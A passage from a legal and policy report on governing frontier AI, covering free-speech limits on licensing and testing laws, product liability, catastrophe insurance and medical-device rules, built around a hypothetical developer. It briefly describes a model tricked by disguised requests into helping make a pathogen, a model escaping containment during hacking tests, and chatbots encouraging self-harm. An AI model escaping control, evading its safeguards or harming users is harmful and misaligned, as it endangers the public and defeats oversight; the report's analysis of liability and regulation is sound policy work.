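| Public disclosure | Rarely applies, because disclosure is itself speech | Probably valid for facts | Probably invalid for opinions about risk |

Suppose a statute required approval before anyone could publish a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to explain why such models are dangerous and why the threshold identifies the dangerous ones rather than, say, a large weather model. Its case would be stronger if the threshold only determined which models were tested, and the agency could refuse a licence only after tests showed that a model substantially helped with mass-casualty weapons or attacks on vital systems. Dunmore could answer that a comparable open-weight model was already available, so refusing a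 licence would achieve little.

Strict scrutiny would also require the government to consider milder measures. Dunmore might offer to remove dangerous biology from the training data, or to give vetted researchers access first. The government would lose if either measure would protect the public as effectively as a ban. Its case would be strongest if the model had given testers working help towards a weapon, and the developer either could not remove that ability or could not keep others from easily restoring it.

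If the Freedman safeguards applied, the agency would have a short deadline and, to refuse permission, would have to go to court and prove the danger. This could make a dangerous release harder to stop, because the developer knows its model best and evidence about rare failures can take months to gather. If the deadline passed without proof, Dunmore could publish, and no later ruling could recall the copies. A licensing system that made Dunmore prove its model safe would avoid this problem but would be much easier to attack as a prior restraint.

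As a compromise, the statute could require Dunmore to submit its test results with its application, and start the agency's deadline only once the file was complete. The agency would still have to justify a refusal before a judge, but it would have the test results when it made its decision. Dunmore would probably complain if officials kept asking for more documents, so the law would need to define exactly what a complete file contains.

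### Mandatory testing

A duty to test a model is easier to defend than a licensing requirement, because Dunmore can test without withholding anything from the public. If the duty applied to internal use, a court might see no burden on speech. The duty would resemble a fire inspection at a newspaper's printing works, which the newspaper cannot refuse just because it prints news.

The speech question becomes more serious if a failed test blocks release. Salib and colleagues considered this in 2024, while California's legislature was debating Senate Bill 1047, which the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required a developer either to certify that it had reasonably excluded certain extremely hazardous abilities or to take precautions against their use. They argued that the bill would survive intermediate scrutiny even if a developer had to shelve a model because no reliable safeguard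 existed. They compared this restriction to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it prevents protesters from burning effigies.

The comparison works well for a test of whether a model can break into computers by itself, but less well for one that grades written answers on biology, because the official must then decide which information is too dangerous to share. Salib and colleagues concede that a regulator would lose even under intermediate scrutiny if they rejected certificates without reading them or deliberately set a standard nobody could meet. Narrow tests, published in advance and tied to physical harm, would reduce both risks. A test that failed models for being "biased" would invite strict scrutiny, because officials would be judging opinions.

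### Mandatory disclosure

The First Amendment also restricts rules that make people speak. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny when the state dictates a message, but they are more lenient when it requires businesses to disclose facts. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no fee" services to mention that clients might still owe costs. Such a requirement is valid if the information is factual and uncontroversial, and if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and not unduly burdensome.

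Two 2024 Ninth Circuit rulings show how a disclosure law can fall outside this exception. One blocked parts of a California law that required large social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism. The other blocked a requirement that online businesses report on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. In both cases, the court objected that the state was making companies express opinions on contested subjects.

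A developer could use these rulings to challenge a duty to publish its own assessment of catastrophic risk. Whether a model could help cause a pandemic is partly a matter of judgment, and the developer may disagree with the official definition of catastrophe. The state could reply that the duty concerns the dangers of a product, not the merits of lawful speech. That reply is stronger when the law requires disclosure of facts, such as test scores, security breaches and accidents, than when it requires a forecast. A law could therefore require the developer to publish its test methods and results while leaving it free to explain why it finds them reassuring.

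*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) warns that state disclosure duties may conflict with the First Amendment and describes California as an early test case. In December 2025, xAI sued the state over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing among other things that it compels speech. These summaries are more factual than a risk forecast, which should help the state defend the law. But a ruling for California would not automatically protect a law that requires companies to predict disasters.

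### Anthropic v. Department of War

The main First Amendment ruling about a frontier developer in 2026 came from a contract dispute. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models under terms that prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department then demanded the right to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained why on February 26.

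The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage national security systems, and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. At a meeting three days earlier, Hegseth had threatened either to apply this label or to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and force it to supply Claude.

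On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) finds that the government unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for them. In a memorandum, the government had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials argued that they would have acted the same way over the contract alone, but the judge noted that they had accepted the restrictions for two years and praised the product.

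This ruling concerns government action against a company for what it said in public. It does not decide whether weights, training or outputs are speech, and the judge expressly left aside Anthropic's separate arguments about discrimination by content and viewpoint. A company in any industry that criticised the Pentagon could have won on the same reasoning. The decision usefully protects developers who warn the public about unsafe uses of AI, but it gives them no new defence against a licensing or testing law.

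The government had also excluded Anthropic under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech, but found that the department had acted because of the refused contract term. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

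The Washington ruling matters for safety because the majority held that a supplier can create a supply chain risk by altering a product so that it refuses some functions, even if the supplier's motives are good. The judge in San Francisco had found that Anthropic could not change or switch off a model once the department had deployed it. The Washington majority answered that the department would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one through training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion, not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. Under the majority's reading, the government could exclude Dunmore from military work because of a refusal that Dunmore trained into its model as a safeguard.

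## Models as products

Product liability lets people claim compensation from a manufacturer when its defective product injures them. Treating Dunmore's model as a product therefore gives the company a financial reason to make it safer, whereas the speech category mainly limits what governments may demand of the company. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) calls tort law, the wider body of law on compensation for injuries, America's default way of governing frontier AI. Product liability does not require Dunmore to get a licence or an official to designate its model. It applies when a product that a company has sold or otherwise distributed causes harm, and the injured person usually brings the case.

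### Three kinds of defect

Until the 1960s, an American injured by a product usually had to show that the seller had broken a contractual promise or that the manufacturer had been careless. Ball notes that contracts often broadly disclaimed such promises and that carelessness was very hard to prove. Courts then developed strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

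A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes a single item differ from its maker's design, such as a cracked rung in a ladder. Such defects will seldom matter for AI because every copy of a model's weights is the same. They might matter if Dunmore loaded the wrong file and served customers a test version without safety training.

A design defect affects every unit of a product because the design itself is dangerous. US courts use two tests for it, and some states combine them. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. This test works fairly well for a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide, but badly for the hosted attack, because ordinary people have no settled expectation of how often a model should detect a disguised request about pathogens.

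Under the risk-utility test, a court weighs the danger of a design against its benefits, and many states expect the claimant to identify a feasible safer design. Suppose a filter on biology questions would cost Dunmore $5 million a year, including the value of the harmless answers it would block, and would prevent an expected $40 million of harm. Leaving it out would probably be a design defect. If the filter made the model useless to hospitals and cost $60 million, leaving it out would probably be lawful.

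The third kind of defect is a failure to warn about a danger that users would not otherwise know about. A warning can help a parent decide whether a child should use a chatbot, but it does not protect against a malicious user, who might learn from it that Dunmore 3 can help make a pathogen.

An injured person can also sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. The judge looks at the company's conduct, such as how long it tested the model, whereas strict liability concerns the condition of the product. The two often overlap in design cases, because a company that rejects a cheap and effective safeguard has usually also been careless. But negligence also applies to services and to things that nobody has sold.

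### Whether software is a product

American product law developed around physical goods. The Restatement, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, defines a product as tangible property distributed commercially. It also counts other things, such as electricity, when people distribute and use them in a similar enough way.

The law usually doesn't treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, eaten mushrooms they picked and needed liver transplants. The court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that software that fails to do its job might be like a chart. A chatbot that misidentifies a mushroom gives the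 same kind of bad information as the book, but it is also software whose developer chose how it should behave.

More recently, some judges have stopped trying to classify software as a whole. *Product Liability and Safety* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026) describes a trend of asking instead whether a particular feature works like something product law already covers, such as a warning, a default setting or a safety guard. In the federal litigation over teenage addiction to social media, claimants challenged features like endless scrolling and missing age checks, and avoided basing their main product claims on other users' posts. Ulmer and colleagues point out that a company may eventually win such a case but still have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments long before trial.

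If a court accepts that a model is a product, Dunmore effectively has a duty to adopt a safer feasible design. For example, it could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse more reliably, add filters or limit what new customers can do. If a competitor already uses a safeguard at reasonable cost, Dunmore will find it hard to argue that the safeguard is impractical. The standard can therefore rise as the industry improves, without a new statute. However, Dunmore may not learn what the standard required until a jury reaches a verdict.

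### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. The judge ruled that it was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from the ideas or words in the conversations. Garcia had made both kinds of claim. The design defects she alleged included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems and the characters' human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that these alleged defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

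The judge let the company rely on its users' right to receive information. She declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage because the company had compared it to video games and social media without explaining what made it expressive.

The ruling on Google matters more for frontier developers. Garcia alleged that Google built the underlying model and helped to integrate it into the app. The judge held that these allegations were enough to sue Google as the maker of a component. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worries that any company that supplies a model for another company's chatbot could become strictly liable for that chatbot. Goldman probably reads too much into the ruling, because Garcia also alleged that Google helped with the integration and that the model itself made the app defective. Dunmore would have a better defence if it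 merely sold standard access to a general model.

Goldman, a law professor, also rejects the judge's distinction between an app's design and its content, arguing that nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app does. This objection is strongest for a language model, because training shapes its words and its behaviour together. The distinction still works for some features. For example, a court can decide whether an app should check a user's age without judging the content of any conversation. Goldman replied that the First Amendment prohibits mandatory age checks, but a month after the judge's ruling, the Supreme Court weakened that reply by upholding a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites.

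The parties agreed to settle before the case reached a jury. The court dismissed it in January 2026 and gave them 90 days to finish the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies settled several other families' suits at the same time. The judge had decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support her claims. Other courts may follow the ruling but do not have to.

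### Florida and eight other states against OpenAI

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in a suit that also names the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). The Florida Attorney General argues that ChatGPT's design is defective under both tests. Under the first, the claim is that ordinary users do not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. Under the second, it is that ChatGPT's dangers outweigh its benefits and that OpenAI could have used safer designs. Florida counts safety testing among these alternatives, and alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week when the model needed months.

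Florida also alleges that the defendants released ChatGPT even though they knew of its potential, as they saw it, to cause human extinction. This may be the most direct attempt so far to bring catastrophic risk into a product case, but it probably adds little to the claim. A claimant has to connect the defect to an injury that has happened, and a danger of extinction did not cause the deaths described in the complaint.

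Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that they relied on consumer protection law. They accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust, reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and misleading the public about its safety. A state that sues for deception does not have to settle whether software is a product. It can also ask a judge to order the company to change its conduct. Meta agreed in August to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

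Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states' demands go beyond chatbots and would restrict OpenAI's development of self-improving models unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. Such an order would require OpenAI to provide evidence of safety before any harm occurs, which ordinary product suits seldom do. But a court may doubt that a law against deceiving consumers covers a model that no consumer has used.

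OpenAI replied that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It pointed to parental controls and break reminders, conceded that no system can be perfect, and called for state policies that cover the whole industry rather than one company. Its protections for children may help it defend against claims about them, but they do not address the allegations about adults.

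Congress could settle by statute whether AI models are products. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers over them. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced that June, would instead protect developers from many suits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, if the developers publish certain information about those models. The AI LEAD Act would strengthen developers' incentive to design safer models, while the RISE Act would weaken that incentive somewhat in return for disclosure.

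### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled by legislation whether AI systems are products, a question still being argued in American courts. It has had common rules on defective products since 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*, and updated them in 2024. The new Directive 2024/2853 covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, and its preamble extends this to AI systems that customers use over the internet. Hosted access to Dunmore 3 will therefore count as a product in the EU. Pure information, such as the text of an e-book, does not count, so lawyers may still argue about whether the directive covers harm caused only by the content of an answer. The directive also exempts some free software.

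A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable uses, cybersecurity and any ability to keep learning after sale. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets.
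- The court presumes a defect if the company withholds that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm (including one in the EU's AI Act), or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
- The court presumes that a proven defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

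The company can rebut each presumption. These rules matter for AI because Dunmore would hold nearly all the evidence, and even its own engineers might not be able to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

The directive also comes close to imposing a duty after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect arose after it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while it still controls the software. Dunmore always controls its hosted model, so it would have to keep repairing weaknesses as people discovered them.

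Under the directive, only people can claim compensation, and only for death, physical or psychological injury, and damage to private property or data. A water company, for example, could not use it to recover the cost of ruined pumps. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but will not have to repay money the agent loses.

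Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that from that day Germany's new rules cover apps, software and AI systems, and let consumers claim for lost data. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there could not enforce the directive directly against a private company. The country's courts would have to apply the old national law, interpreting it as far as possible in line with the new rules. The United Kingdom still has its 1987 statute, which is based on the 1985 directive and does not clearly cover software supplied without a physical object.

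### Expected harm and expected liability

American and European product law both work mainly through the prospect of paying compensation, so their effect is limited by what a developer can pay. Suppose that Dunmore, which is worth $50 billion, has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, rather than the $500 billion in the earlier example. The expected harm doubles to $1 billion a year, but Dunmore's expected liability is still at most $50 million, or five cents for each dollar of expected harm.

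The real figure would probably be lower, because victims would have to trace the harm to Dunmore and prove a defect, and US courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that had lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage. Most of the harm from a cyberattack that closed thousands of shops for a month might also be purely financial.

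In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, doubts that inability to pay is the AI industry's main problem. The largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion liability, although many startups could not. Trout argues that competition for customers and founders' overconfidence distort safety decisions more. This is convincing for a $20 billion accident, but even a company with $400 billion could pay only 40 percent of the damage from a $1 trillion disaster.

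Trout also notes that when a product hurts its buyers, they can discipline the company by no longer buying it. Most victims of a pandemic would not be Dunmore's customers, so they could not have put this pressure on it.

### Mandatory insurance

One response is to require developers to carry insurance. According to Trout, no company appears to have more than about $20 billion of commercial liability cover, and the combined surplus of US property and casualty insurers is about $1.1 trillion. If Dunmore had to buy $20 billion of cover, the most that victims could collect would rise to $70 billion. The expected payout would be $70 million a year, still only 7 percent of the expected harm.

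Insurance could do more by changing what Dunmore does. An insurer with $20 billion at stake may inspect the company, demand safeguards and raise the premium if Dunmore refuses, but it may also fail to do so. Insurance can also make customers less careful because someone else bears the loss, and Trout cites insurers that underpriced policies to win business or encouraged box-ticking. Trout therefore recommends a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophic risk, encourages a specialised insurer for a few major developers, and stops each developer from setting up its own insurer.

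Insurers are unlikely to offer such cover without a mandate. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists the conditions that make a risk insurable, including independent losses and a limit on the largest loss. Frontier models fit these conditions poorly. House fires in different cities rarely have the same cause, but a weakness in Dunmore 3 would affect its customers in ninety countries at once.

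### Pooled cover, as in nuclear power

The nuclear industry faced a similar difficulty in the 1950s. The Price-Anderson Act, passed in 1957, now requires each American reactor operator to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, which brings the total available to roughly $16 billion. The act also limits the industry's liability, and Congress decides what to do about any damage above the limit.

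Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes similar rules for AI. Developers would be strictly liable for critical accidents, up to a legal cap, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. The cap would make the risk easier to insure. Trout argues it would weaken incentives less than one might fear, since a company's assets already limit what it can pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) favours an insurer owned jointly by the leading developers. It also suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

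The table applies these ideas to the $1 trillion disaster. The last row assumes that ten developers, including Dunmore, each promise to contribute $10 billion. Dunmore's share comes out of its own assets, so the pool adds $90 billion.

| Arrangement | Most that victims could collect | Expected payout per year | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunmore's assets alone | $50 billion | $50 million | 5% |
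| Assets and $20 billion of insurance | $70 billion | $70 million | 7% |
| Assets and a pool of ten developers | $140 billion | $140 million | 14% |

Money from the other nine developers would help victims but would not directly increase Dunmore's own losses. Contributing would give those developers a strong reason to watch Dunmore, and they would understand its work better than an ordinary insurer would. But they are also its competitors, so Dunmore would hesitate to show them its research. Reactors are easier to pool because there are more than ninety of them and their designs are familiar. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that the members of an AI pool might also disagree about what counts as an AI incident.

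The government could insure the losses that private insurers can't. Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) suggests charging developers for this cover in line with the risk they create. At a fair price, Dunmore would pay close to the full $1 billion a year, and halving its risk would save it about $500 million. However, the government would need a good estimate of the risk, and a price based on one chance in 10,000 would provide only a tenth of the intended incentive. Insurance could pay nobody after human extinction, so the charge would matter only for its effect on developers' behaviour.

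### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes another solution, which is to punish developers for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. Courts would add punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss, when the accident came from a weakness that also creates a risk too large to insure.

Suppose that the weakness behind Dunmore's $1 trillion risk also causes a $100 million accident about once every ten years. Liability leaves $950 million of expected harm a year uncovered. To cover this, a court would have to add $9.5 billion to the award for each $100 million accident. Dunmore could pay that and would have a strong reason to repair the weakness early.

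The largest legal obstacle is that a $9.5 billion punitive award would be 95 times the victim's loss. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Trout adds that suitable near misses may be hard to find, and that such awards give developers a noisy signal about what to fix. A jury that saw one escaped model would have to guess how often a similar escape would kill thousands of people. Weil's proposal is still useful because it would make a developer pay before the catastrophe, while the developer still has money, but it would probably need a statute.

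### When a criminal uses the model

In the hosted attack, Dunmore would argue that the person who made the pathogen caused the deaths. Lawyers call such a person's act an intervening cause, and it can end the manufacturer's liability. The manufacturer usually remains liable if the crime was foreseeable, especially if it omitted a precaution meant to prevent that kind of crime.

Judges have differed over whether manufacturers can be liable when terrorists misuse their products. In 1999 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the makers of fertiliser that terrorists had turned into the 1993 World Trade Center bomb. The claimants had argued that a less explosive formula was available, but the court found that the makers had no duty to prevent the attack and had not legally caused it. In 2003 a judge in New York allowed claims that Boeing should have fitted the planes hijacked on September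 11, 2001, with stronger cockpit doors, which are there partly to keep intruders out.

Like fertiliser, a general-purpose model has many harmless uses. But Dunmore's refusals and filters exist to stop dangerous users, which makes them more like the door. If Dunmore had known of a cheap fix for the disguised requests and ignored it, a jury could reasonably find Dunmore liable. Dunmore could argue that the attacker would have found the same help elsewhere.

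Florida's suit against OpenAI may be an early test of whether a developer is liable when someone else misuses its model. According to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the state points to the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. EU law is clearer, because under the product liability directive a company's liability is not reduced when a third party's act contributes to damage from a defective product. The claimant must still prove that the model was defective, and showing that a determined criminal tricked it once may not be enough.

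### Harm from a model that nobody sold

Product liability fits the escape case poorly. Dunmore has not sold or distributed the successor model, so US law probably would not treat it as a product. The EU directive can cover a product that its maker puts to commercial use without selling it, but the first use must take place in the Union, and Dunmore runs the model in San Francisco. The directive also excludes claims by businesses, which make up most of the victims.

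The businesses could sue for negligence instead. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* suggests that negligence fits the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face better than the main federal computer-crime statute, which requires intent. A court could ask whether a careful company would have tested its models with the safety classifiers off and in an environment that failed to contain them, as OpenAI did. The answer would depend partly on what other laboratories do, although a practice that is common in a young industry can still be careless.

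Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes applying a stricter rule to advanced AI. Under this rule, people who carry out unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, must pay for the resulting harm even if they were careful. Courts mainly consider whether the activity is uncommon and whether it remains very dangerous despite reasonable care. Testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its safeguards off is a plausible candidate for the rule, but ordinary office use of a chatbot is not. Unlike product liability, the rule would cover internal use, though compensation would still be limited by what the developer can pay.

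After the breach, fifteen state attorneys general tried to change OpenAI's conduct without waiting for such a ruling. In a letter announced by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they asked the company to stop all tests of the kind that had led to the hacking until it could show that it could run them in a controlled and responsible way. Complying would have meant proving safety for a model still inside the laboratory, but the states would have needed a court order to enforce their request.

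## Models as medical devices, and the proposal for similar approval of all frontier models

Before a company can sell a pacemaker in the United States, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is safe and works. Product liability, by contrast, mostly makes a company pay after its product has hurt someone. Some AI products are already medical devices. Several people have also proposed that the government approve every frontier model before release, much as the FDA approves devices and drugs, even if the model has nothing to do with medicine.

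### When software becomes a medical device

Device law applies to a product based on its intended use, the purpose its maker claims for it. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA can also infer a purpose from a product's design and advertising, but not solely from the maker's knowledge that customers use it for that purpose. This helps Dunmore, which sells Dunmore 3 to hospitals but makes no medical claims.

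Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the exclusions, which include software for running a hospital, keeping patient records or encouraging a healthy lifestyle. Software that helps clinicians make decisions is also exempt if it meets four conditions. The first three are that it does not analyse medical images or signals, that it works from medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge, and that its recommendations go to a health professional, not to a patient. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the fourth, that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and need not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. The best way for a language model to meet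 this condition is probably to cite the guideline or study behind its advice, because its own account of its reasoning may be wrong.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance documents on decision support and on wellness products. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, and notes that neither document mentions AI. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Makary also said software "simply providing information" could avoid FDA regulation, as long as its maker does not market it as medical-grade. A wristband marketed as giving clinical blood pressure readings would still be a medical device.

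The same weights can therefore be part of a regulated device in one product and unregulated in another. Suppose that four products run on hosted access to Dunmore 3:

| Product | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dunmore's general assistant, which some customers ask about chest pain | Not a device | No medical purpose claimed |
| A tool that schedules a hospital's staff | Not a device | Administrative software |
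| A tool that suggests treatments to doctors and shows its sources | Exempt if it meets all four conditions | Decision support for professionals |
| An app that tells heart patients when to change their dose | Device | Treatment advice to patients |

The maker of the heart app, not Dunmore, owes the duties. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that does not change its policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the app's maker would have to evaluate the finished device, whoever trained the underlying model. Dunmore could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about its model for app makers to cite, but this would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

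### Chatbots that answer medical questions

OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to the San Francisco radio station KALW (2026). In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, which can read a user's medical records. Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care Without the Hospital* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their health products are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

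The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that such a disclaimer does not settle the matter. This is persuasive for a product that has "health" in its name and invites people to upload test results, but less so for a general assistant that knows some medicine.

The FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices" (Innolitics, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, 2026), but Covington notes that the FDA's paper does not say which functions count as devices. If a product is a device, the FDA would look at the substance of its advice, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. The agency treats advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain as high-risk. A general chatbot can give the same advice without FDA review, so a company that builds a narrow medical product and tests it carefully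 may face more regulation than one whose chatbot will discuss any illness.

### Classes and routes to market

US law puts devices in class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) or class III (high risk). Most class I devices need no review before sale. The others generally reach the market by one of three routes. The review times below are the FDA's goals for most applications and exclude days the agency spends waiting for the maker to answer questions.

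| Route | Typical use | What the maker must show | Review goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Class II devices | The device is substantially equivalent to one legally on sale | 90 days |
| De Novo request | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | Regulatory controls can reasonably assure that it is safe and effective | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Scientific evidence, usually from patients, that it is safe and effective | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory panel |

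The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96 percent of the 1,247 entries in an earlier version had come through the 510(k) route.

One of these products is UpDoc, an app that talks to adults with type 2 diabetes about their insulin. A clinician sets the treatment plan, and the app calculates the dose within it. The FDA received the application on September 29, 2025, and cleared the app 85 days later. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* compares the app with an existing insulin system and lists no clinical study, although the company tested whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely.

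UpDoc's maker says the app uses large language models. But the FDA's record does not mention one, and The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) states that no authorised device uses generative AI. The disagreement may arise because, according to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm works out the dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cites 2024 press reports that UpDoc used GPT-4, which also ran ChatGPT. If the cleared version also used GPT-4, the same model was part of both a regulated device and an unregulated chatbot.

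Device makers can get some changes approved in advance. A predetermined change control plan describes what the maker will alter and how it will check the result, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. UpDoc's plan covers new languages, new brands of insulin and some dosing features. Every updated version must pass all of its automated tests, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same dose. A major change in intended use would need a new application.

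Once a device is on sale, its maker must register it, run a quality system and report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused, usually within 30 days. Makers of devices that can connect to the internet must also have a plan to find and fix security flaws.

Whether software falls under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation also depends on the maker's intended purpose. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Notified bodies, which are private organisations designated by governments, review these products. The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can check, so a decision-support tool may need outside review in the EU but not in the US.

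None of these rules would have stopped the hosted attack on Dunmore 3, because helping someone make a pathogen is not a medical use.

### The case for approving frontier models

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that, like the FDA with drugs, could keep certain dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers showed that the algorithms were safe and effective. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI* defines approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. The FDA can refuse a drug simply because its maker has not done the required trials. Under similar rules, a developer would have a strong reason to test its model thoroughly, since it could not earn anything from the model until it did.

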